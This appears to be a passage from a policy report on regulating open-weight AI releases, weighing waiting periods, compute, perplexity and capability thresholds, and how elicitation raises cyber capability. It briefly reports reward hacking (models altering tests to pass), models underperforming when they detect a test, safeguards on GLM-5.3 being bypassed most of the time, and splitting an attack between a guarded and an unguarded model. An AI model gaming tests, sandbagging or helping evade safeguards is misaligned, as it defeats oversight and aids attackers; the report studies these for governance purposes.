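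A government can lengthen the buffer by forecasting abilities earlier or delaying their spread. Toner therefore supports keeping the strongest new models private for some months, but opposes trying to contain them indefinitely because that would require ever more intrusive surveillance and still fail.

Cybersecurity has already had one such buffer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build complete cyberattacks, and gave it only to selected defenders. Those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a report by Anthropic staff (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The buffer lasted between four and five months, until late August, when Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks.

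Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox exploited the delay before users did so. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the cost of each attack at only about $1,000 of computing. Browser makers could reduce this danger by delivering fixes sooner, which would also help against closed models.

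Toner admits that a buffer may be too short. Infrastructure companies might take years to change their practices. A new technique could also make people much better at hacking with models they have already downloaded, which would end the buffer without any new release. Toner doesn't apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have little experience of adapting to that.

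### Thinking Machines' two questions

The American company Thinking Machines Lab has tried to build these ideas into its own decisions. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) sets out two questions, "Is the model safe?" and "Is the ecosystem ready?" To answer the first, the company tests which harmful tasks a model can complete, how easily people could use it for them, and what happens once someone removes its guardrails. The second covers whether other organisations can fix their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and whether researchers have built AI tools that strengthen defences at scale. The company then chooses the most open form of release that the evidence supports, and may open a model further when defences improve.

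The company applied this approach to Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models it released in 2026. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly assessed whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Its own tests covered weapons, cyberattack and other misuse, and included harmful requests paired with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages. The two models did about as well as other open-weight models on all of these tests.

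Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous an attacker could make them.

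A model that is no more capable than existing ones can still make harm easier if it is simpler to customise, or if it accepts images and sound as well as text. Thinking Machines considered these factors as well as Inkling's abilities, and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. But Inkling was an easy case for the readiness question, because defenders' preparedness matters most when a model is ahead of its open rivals.

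For a model like that, the company proposes to widen access in stages. Defenders would use the model first, through a monitored service, to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted groups could then fine-tune it on the company's servers to build defensive tools, and vetted safety researchers could study its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone published the weights. Hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than ordinary API access, but the host can still watch for abuse and cut people off. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in hosted fine-tuning because it runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker.

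The stages need not end in publication. The company has not yet decided what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next, what should halt it, or how to measure readiness. Until someone settles these points, a regulator could not enforce the approach, and a developer in a hurry could declare the ecosystem ready at any time.

In its staged release of GLM-5.3, Z.AI gave vetted partners only two weeks with the model before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.AI argued that publication would itself help defenders, and there is some evidence for that. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after guardrails had prevented American models from helping.

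### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

A proposal from October 2026 would require some developers to publish weights. America's leading AI companies want Congress to give them an antitrust safe harbor, which would legally protect cooperation on security threats such as the theft of their models. They might need it because, as Felstead (2025) explains, joint safety testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce or to exchange sensitive information may break antitrust law.

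The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, suggests that in exchange for the safe harbor, companies should have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations. The three argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies release open weights too irregularly for anyone to plan around.

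This would take the final judgement away from the company that built the model. The evaluators would still need a capability threshold to decide what counts as a pass, and a published schedule would pressure them to approve models by a certain date. The trade would also bind only companies that want American antitrust protection, which leaves out Z.AI and Moonshot.

### A waiting period as a trigger

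A regulator could turn the adaptation buffer into a numerical rule. Developers could publish a model's weights once a closed model of equal ability had been publicly available for a set time. If that time is *W* days and the open-weight model is ready *l* days after the first closed model to match it, the developer would have to wait another *W* − *l* days, or could publish at once if *l* is larger than *W*.

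Raschka's published figures show what this would mean in practice. For each open-weight release, Raschka found the day a public closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a measure of general ability designed for comparing models over time. The last two columns apply waiting periods of 90 and 180 days.

| Model | Lag when the weights came out | Further wait, 90-day rule | Further wait, 180-day rule |
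|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 26 days | 116 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | 19 days | 109 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | None | 85 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | None | 50 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days | None | 5 days |

The rule imposes the longest delays on the models closest to the frontier. It also adjusts as the field advances, so nobody has to keep revising a training compute threshold like 10²⁵ FLOP. But it depends on measuring the lag correctly, and published estimates range from two to seven months.

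UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models in July 2026. CAISI assessed the same model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assessed GLM-5.3 using a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI had earlier used the general ECI.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
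|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days on 3 December |

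Part of the difference comes from the measurement's end date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If a new leading open-weight model arrived every 90 days and was always 64 days behind on arrival, the lag would climb from 64 days to 154 before each new release and average 109. An average over several months will therefore be longer than the lag on release day, even if both are correct.

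The size of the gap also depends on which ability is measured. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general, while the two Epoch AI figures suggest that open-weight models as a group are further behind in cybersecurity. UK AISI measured a cyber lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so that gap had narrowed by July 2026, but Epoch AI found that the general gap grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

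Testing methods add more uncertainty. UK AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly, so the true lag may be shorter. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, but companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks for every period, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was designed.

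A lag in months is also a poor measure of how far ahead the best closed models are. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models take about 4.4 months to match closed ones on the length of task they can complete. Closed models double that length every 5.5 months, so the best ones can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If they doubled it every three months, the same lag would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long, and defenders would have the same amount of time to prepare for a larger increase in capability.

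These differences could change when a model may be released. Under a five-month waiting period, GLM-5.2 would have qualified for immediate release on CAISI's measure of general ability, but not on its measure of cyber ability. A cautious regulator would measure each dangerous ability separately and base its decision on the shortest lag.

Even a perfectly measured waiting period has weaknesses. During the wait, the matching closed model is available only with its safeguards on, so attackers may first get its full abilities when the open-weight model appears. A developer whose model had no closed equal could never publish it, unless the regulator counted the wait from when the developer first offered the model through a monitored service. Waiting also does no good unless defenders use the time. A better rule would combine a minimum wait with signs of readiness, such as how many of the serious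 flaws found by early testers have been fixed on users' machines.

### Small steps that add up

Another problem with judging each release against what is already available is that every release becomes part of the comparison for the next. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises developers' assessments of this kind for relying on a "moving target", with no external oversight. The AI Diffusion Rule's limit on closed models would have loosened in the same way.

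If the half-point allowance in the earlier example of biological attacks applied separately to each release, six releases could all pass and together raise the yearly chance of a successful attack from 1% to 4%. Defenders would have to cut the risk by half a point between releases to keep it from rising.

Open-weight models' scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks, rose in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 24%, and Kimi K3 scored 32% in July, as UK AISI and CAISI reported. In August Z.AI reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A rule that let each model beat the best open-weight score by up to ten points would have allowed K3 and blocked GLM-5.3. But Z.AI could have got round the rule by first releasing two weaker versions that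 scored 42% and 52%.

A regulator can prevent this by comparing every model with the tools available on the same fixed date, as OpenAI does when it measures biological help against those of 2021. But the regulator would then hold back models that merely duplicate what people can already download, which is the problem critics had with fixed limits.

One compromise would be to cap the total increase in risk since a fixed date. If the cap were two percentage points, four releases that each added half a point would reach it, and the next developer would have to wait until better defences had brought the risk down. This requires risk estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. Releases from countries outside the regulator's control would also count towards the cap, and once it was reached, domestic developers would have to hold back even models that added almost no risk.

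## Do compute and perplexity track danger when post-training drives progress?

Post-training can make a model much more capable without changing its base model's perplexity, and may add little training compute. The loss of OpenAI's base models fell only slowly until early 2026, but progress in capabilities did not slow to match. Epoch AI found that from April 2024 the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew about 90% faster than before, around the time reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning.

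In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that models become more capable through more pretraining. Where that assumption fails, a threshold on compute or perplexity can miss a dangerous model. Evidence published in the second half of 2026 gives some idea of how large these misses could be.

### Similar losses, different abilities

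Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki's proposal for perplexity limits by comparing OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal index of general ability. The table lists Kaplan's main examples, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), in order of release.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
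| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

The models o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer, a skill that OpenAI taught them with reinforcement learning. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002, which means the probability the model typically gave to the correct token rose from 40.5% to 40.6%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, and they scored 130, 133 and 140.

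A rule covering every model with a loss of 0.89 or less would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher. Covering o3 would have required raising the limit to 0.902, and at 0.904 the rule would also have covered GPT-4o, the weakest of the four. A limit of 0.903 would have separated o3 from GPT-4o, but the difference between their losses is too small to base a rule on, given how little held-out text OpenAI used.

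*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's summary that a low loss usually means a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a high loss does not rule out much greater ability. GPT-4.5 fits this summary, since it had a low loss and scored higher than GPT-4o. A low loss therefore gives a regulator good reason to test a model, but a high loss is not a good reason to skip the tests. This makes loss inadequate as a filter, which has to clear models as well as flag them.

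Anthropic's index needs to be interpreted with care. According to the online explainer *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added its own tests. The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the two sets of data, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Outsiders also cannot recalculate Anthropic's scores, and Anthropic competes with the company whose proposal it was answering.

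However, the ranking of GPT-4.5 and o3 does not depend on the index. OpenAI reported scores of 38% for GPT-4.5 and 69% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

A better objection to Kaplan's examples is that they all come from 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, according to thezvi. Perplexity would probably have been a poor trigger during the stall and a better one afterward, but a regulator choosing a threshold can't know whether pretraining will stall or improve next.

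### Where a loss limit would push developers

Kaplan's second argument is that if companies agree to limit only pretraining, they will put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. Faisal says the likely result is smaller pretrained models with heavier post-training, which may be less safe.

Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning carries a higher risk of producing a model that departs from what people intended. The model practises in environments, which are simulated tasks scored automatically, and a badly designed one can reward the wrong behaviour. For example, if a programming task gives points whenever the tests pass, a model can earn them by altering the tests. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, reports that Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

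Another problem, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), is that companies could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls the result an overhang. Researchers would keep discovering improvements they couldn't use under the limit, and a company could catch up very quickly if the limit were relaxed or if it broke the limit. Thieves or competitors might also obtain the unused methods.

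Both arguments concern limits on development. A release trigger should cause much less overhang, because a company can still pretrain as strong a model as it likes if it keeps the weights private or accepts the control. The incentive to shift towards reinforcement learning depends on which control the trigger imposes. A developer probably wouldn't redesign its training to avoid two weeks of outside testing, but it might do so to avoid a ban on publication if its business depends on open releases. It could stay within the limit by starting with a weaker base model and doing more post-training. Such a model might also be smaller, so more people could afford to run it.

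Kaplan does not reject shared limits. The post proposes tracking three things alongside loss: a model's general ability after post-training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first would flag o3, but it requires a finished model and a set of capability tests, and perplexity was appealing largely because it needs neither.

### How fast a fixed perplexity limit goes out of date

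Kaplan's pairs of models show that loss and ability can diverge, but a regulator also needs to know how far they usually diverge. Ivanov estimated this for open-weight models in November 2026.

Ivanov used 19 reasoning models that had both an ECI score and an available base model. Their developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026, and they have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of each base model, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula of this form:

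ECI = *a* − *b* × (log-perplexity of the base model) + *c* × (release date of the finished model, in years)

For a fixed limit, the constant that matters is *c*, the expected yearly rise in score among models whose base models have the same perplexity. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The fit explains 90% of the variation (R² = 0.90).

For comparison, Ivanov applied Epoch AI's method for measuring the frontier to open-weight models alone. The best of them gained 13.3 points a year in the same era (90% interval: 11.6 to 14.9). Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52% (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov notes that if these figures held for the whole industry, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress.

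The estimate implies that, under a release rule with a fixed perplexity threshold, models that narrowly avoid control would score about 6.9 points higher each year. After two years, the expected increase would be 13.8 points. The leading open-weight models took about a year to gain that much.

The regulator could compensate by raising the threshold by *c*/*b* each year, so that the control covered weaker and weaker base models. If a fall of 0.01 in log-perplexity went with a gain of 2 ECI points (an invented figure), *b* would be 200 and the threshold would have to rise by 6.9/200, or about 0.035, a year.

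The estimate is less exact than this arithmetic suggests, because it is based on only nineteen models, some from the same developers. When Ivanov made larger changes to the method, such as using only one laboratory's models, the result changed more, although 52% stayed within the margin of error every time. The date also captures every improvement during those 18 months other than changes in the base model's loss. Better reinforcement learning is probably the largest part, but the figure could include longer reasoning at the time of use, or training aimed at the benchmarks in the index.

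Ivanov is also unsure whether the trend applies to the leading closed models, especially if a cap left post-training as the only way to improve. Developers would then have more reason to invest in post-training, which could raise the gain above 6.9 points a year. But without better base models, they could also hit diminishing returns and gain less.

About half of the progress in open-weight models was associated with better base models, so perplexity carries a good deal of information about ability. But a fixed perplexity limit would miss the other half. The 6.9 points are also an average, so they don't show the sudden jump that a single release can bring.

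### GLM-5.3: a large gain on an unchanged base

One such jump came in August 2026, when Z.AI introduced GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. According to Z.AI's announcement, as reported in 光子星球's *实测GLM-5.3* (2026), the two models share the same base and all the improvement came from post-training. The scores in the table are from Z.AI's launch, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) and 雷峰网's *GLM-5.3 来了*, except for GLM-5.2's ExploitBench result, which UK AISI and CAISI reported in July.

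| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into working attacks) | 24% | 54.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long programming projects) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Perplexity of the base model | The same | The same |

GLM-5.3 is a more serious case than o3 because it involves a dangerous ability and public weights. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They also report that CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in a 17 September assessment. But 雷峰网 notes that GLM-5.3 was strongest at finding and confirming flaws, and still had room to improve at exploiting them in depth.

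Any perplexity threshold would have placed either both models or neither under the control. The same is true of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. Two of the leading open-weight developers made large gains in offensive cyber ability within about three months of each other, and measuring their base models would not have detected either gain.

Measured compute would have risen if the rule counted post-training, but it is hard to say by how much. Z.AI's methods show why the count can be misleading. 雷峰网 describes two of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates the model only after a whole batch of attempts has finished, so one slow task holds up all the others. Training on long tasks also often collapsed after about 160 steps. Z.AI's SAO method updates the model as soon as each attempt ends, and it kept training stable for more than 1,000 steps.

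The second method, IndexShare, reduces the work of deciding which earlier tokens the model should attend to. Each group of four layers shares one component for this task, where previously each layer had its own. With a million tokens of context, this cuts the number of operations per token by a factor of 2.9. A developer who adopted it could train on about three times as many tokens at that context length with the same total FLOP. A rule that counts operations could therefore show no increase from one model to the next, despite much more training.

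### How a FLOP limit loosens each year

Pretraining has also become more efficient. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity on standard texts halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and colleagues, used scores on many benchmarks instead and found a faster rate of improvement.

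If the compute needed for a fixed level of ability halves every *h* months, then after *t* months a model trained at a fixed compute threshold can reach a level that would once have taken 2^(*t*/*h*) times as much compute. The EU AI Act, with its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, came into force in August 2024, so by December 2026 *t* was 28 months. The table shows the effect for the middle and both ends of the 2024 estimate's range.

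| Halving time | Gain in efficiency per year | Compute needed in August 2024 to match a 10²⁵ FLOP model of December 2026 | Threshold that would keep the original strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 8.8 × 10²³ |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 4.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²³ |

On the middle estimate, the EU's threshold now fails to cover models that would have taken about eleven times the threshold compute to train when the Act began. To offset this, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to just under 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cover DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

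It would also bring in many others. A run of 8.8 × 10²³ operations would cost less than $300,000 at the end of 2026, based on Heim and Koessler's figures for the cost of computing. Many universities and small companies can afford that, and exempting them was one of the main attractions of a compute threshold.

These figures leave out most of what post-training adds, because Ho and colleagues' first study measured efficiency by perplexity. A fixed compute limit allows more capable models over time because developers reach a given perplexity with less compute and because they get more ability out of a model with that perplexity. Only the second change weakens a perplexity limit, which is the best argument for preferring perplexity to compute, even though perplexity misses models like GLM-5.3.

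Epoch AI compared two of OpenAI's closed models and concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training. A compute limit set between the two would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary, since the new methods were probably not yet mature enough for OpenAI to use at GPT-4.5's scale, and it predicted that training compute would rise again with GPT-6.

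Kaplan's post revealed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. 凤凰网 reports that many were far below that figure. Outside estimates had put the leading models of late 2026 at roughly 10²⁷, which was at least ten times too high for these Claude models. Biden's 2023 executive order and California's SB 53, from 2025, both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ to cover the most advanced models, but several of the most advanced models of 2026 fall below it.

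Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods sooner. But this advantage depends on the company's total compute, which a limit on the training of a single model does not measure.

### Less danger at the same compute

Proxies can also wrongly flag a safer model as dangerous. The clearest example is *Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. It tested whether a developer could protect an open-weight model by excluding hazardous material from its training data.

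The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed text related to biological threats. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of technical terms, and in the more selective version of the filter, they then used a small language model to select which of those documents to discard. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute.

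The filtered models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and the researchers saw no loss on tests of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods, most of which fail within a few dozen steps.

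Each of these models took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train by the formula 6*ND*, with or without the filter, so a compute threshold would treat them all alike. Perplexity on general text would probably not distinguish them either, since hazardous biology makes up a tiny part of such text and the models were otherwise about equally able. A developer that used the filter would get no credit for it under either metric, and so would have less reason to use it.

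The result comes from small models, and a larger one might infer more of the missing knowledge from the remaining data. Users could also supply the missing information themselves. Halving several biology datasets for OpenAI's gpt-oss had little apparent effect, which suggests that a partial filter achieves much less than a thorough one.

Filtering training data probably works better for removing knowledge than skills. A model can be a good general assistant without having read about particular pathogens. Writing an exploit draws on the same understanding of code as fixing a bug, so that skill is much harder to remove. Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, for example, only slightly reduced its ability to exploit flaws. Careful filtering may therefore make compute and perplexity overstate a model's danger in biology, but this is less likely in cybersecurity.

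### Can regulators keep tightening the line?

Defenders of these proxies can fairly answer most of these objections by saying that a first filter only has to find the models worth testing, and that the regulator can tighten it when it starts to miss some.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, support perplexity limits, though they accept that the limits are incomplete and that companies could game them. They argue that a first version would set "a baseline standard that could be iteratively amended over time", and that people would probably notice any flagrant abuse. In their view, a limit that ignores post-training is incomplete, but it isn't harmful unless it crowds out better measures. They think the benefit of having any real standard most likely outweighs that risk, partly because governments and companies could later extend the standard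 to post-training.

If crossing the threshold triggers only a test, the rule handles the *Deep Ignorance* case well, because a filtered model can pass and the developer loses only a few weeks. This also addresses much of Ivanov's result, since an annual review can keep up with a drift of 6.9 points a year.

Amending a standard after it fails makes sense for limits on development, because a company can still lock up a model it should not have trained. The approach is less convincing for an open-weight model like GLM-5.3, because the release that shows the standard was too loose also makes the weights permanently available. A release trigger therefore needs a safety margin from the start, and the size of that margin should depend on the largest gain that post-training might plausibly bring, which may be several times the average.

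A regulator could make better use of either proxy by using it to select model families for testing. Once a base model crossed a deliberately low threshold, every later version built on it would have to pass capability tests before release, however little compute the developer had added. Under this rule, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would both have been tested if the threshold was low enough to catch the base models they share with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The rule would require more tests, most of them on harmless updates.

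Even this covers only developers who ask for permission. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. Something similar may be true of the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. GLM-5.2's weights had been public for two months when Z.AI showed how much more capable post-training could make a model built on the same base. Any well-funded group with a copy could have attempted similar post-training.

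## Do capability thresholds hold as elicitation improves?

Capability tests can detect what post-training has added to a model by the day of the test, but not what people will add after its weights are published. If a regulator had tested and cleared GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the tests would not have shown what the same base model could do as GLM-5.3 in August, after more work by Z.AI.

### A score is a lower bound

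A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do that task, but one that fails might succeed with a different prompt, other tools, more running time or further training. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the weights can do, and the elicitation gap is the difference between that score and what a more determined user could achieve. Models may also perform below their real ability when they detect a test.

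The token limit used in testing can decide whether a model passes. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a limit of 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a rule barred release at 20%, that model would pass in a laboratory that used the lower limit but could fail in one that used the higher limit.

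### Prompts, tools and agent software

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much people can improve a trained model. Different techniques help on different tests, so they converted each gain into training compute. If a technique raises the score of a model trained with compute *C* to a level that would otherwise require training compute *C*′, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

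For example, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 generated 100 answers to each maths problem in a set, and a second model picked the best one. The pair did better than a 175-billion-parameter version used alone, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26. The table gives this result and some of the others.

| Technique | What it adds | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
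|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | An instruction to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Toolformer | Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and maths | 0.1% | 1 |
| LATS | Agent software that tries, checks and revises many courses of action | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 |
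| Verification | A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 |
| Self-made exercises | Fine-tuning on puzzles that the model wrote and a program checked | Over 22 on programming | 0.04% | 1 |
| Orca | Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. With such a technique, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold, could match one trained at the threshold on the tasks the technique suits.

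These figures describe the models of 2023 and earlier, and several are probably too high. Davidson and colleagues took results from other researchers' papers, and researchers tend to report the tests on which their technique does best. The estimate for chain of thought comes from comparing two of Google's PaLM models, and the larger one had too little training for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it is. The gains also can't simply be multiplied, because two techniques that are each worth a factor of five will probably give less than a factor of 25 on the same task.

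Prompting probably contributes less to later gains than it used to, because developers now train their models to reason at length without being told to. Tools and agent software can still add abilities that the model did not have on its own. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system that connected several copies of GPT-4 to web search, technical manuals and a robot that handles liquids. Given a single instruction, the system could look up a substance, plan the procedure, write the code for the robot and carry out the synthesis. It did this without any change to GPT-4's weights, and a test without the robot would not have shown that it could carry out the synthesis.

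### Fine-tuning and help from other models

Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, typically used less than 1% of the original training compute in 2023. Leading developers now spend far more on post-training, so the possible gains are larger but fewer people can afford to reproduce them. However, someone who downloads a model doesn't have to invent the methods, because developers and academics publish many of them. A technique published in 2028 can be applied to weights released in 2026.

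People can also combine an open-weight model with other models. They can train it on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, which let the 13-billion-parameter model Orca roughly match ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. They can use a second model to check its answers, as in the maths example. They can also split a task between models. For example, someone planning a cyberattack could give a closed model the difficult parts that look harmless, and give the parts it would refuse to an open-weight model without safeguards.

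How dangerous a published model becomes therefore depends partly on models that do not yet exist, and no test of the published model alone can measure that part of the danger.

### Running the same weights for longer

The clearest recent evidence on elicitation concerns running time, because researchers can change the number of tokens a model may use while keeping its weights fixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 closed models and seven benchmarks, though not every model took every test. The researchers kept the agent software simple. When the record of a model's work exceeded 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, it could also submit an answer, reconsider and submit another.

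The table shows how much six models gained on average on those five benchmarks when their budgets rose above the usual level.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
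| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Results vary widely between models around these averages, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The two software benchmarks gained little because evaluators already allow millions of tokens for them. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where the usual token budget is tiny but a much larger one hardly helped.

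Larger token budgets had some of their strongest effects in cybersecurity. All ten models that attempted UK AISI's capture-the-flag puzzles were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. UK AISI also tested models, including Kimi K3, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 15.6 with 100 million, according to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the whole attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

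UK AISI measures an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time. When the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, one recent model's horizon on narrow cyber tasks grew from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the most capable models, it grew from roughly two hours to 14 hours. A regulator who considered a 14-hour horizon dangerous but tested with 2.5 million tokens would have to set the threshold at about two hours to catch the same models.

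*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a similar result on another set of offensive cyber tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon, here measured at a 50% success rate, rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. Some of that rise may come from the second attempt itself, because the researchers did not rerun the tasks the model had already solved.

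Low token budgets lower scores most on long tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which are often the ones that matter most for a serious attack.

UK AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the average success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In the example of the model that goes from 5% to 30%, the budget doubles about 4.6 times, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If this continued, the model would reach 50% at about 650 million tokens. UK AISI estimated that 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attempt using 650 million would cost about $300.

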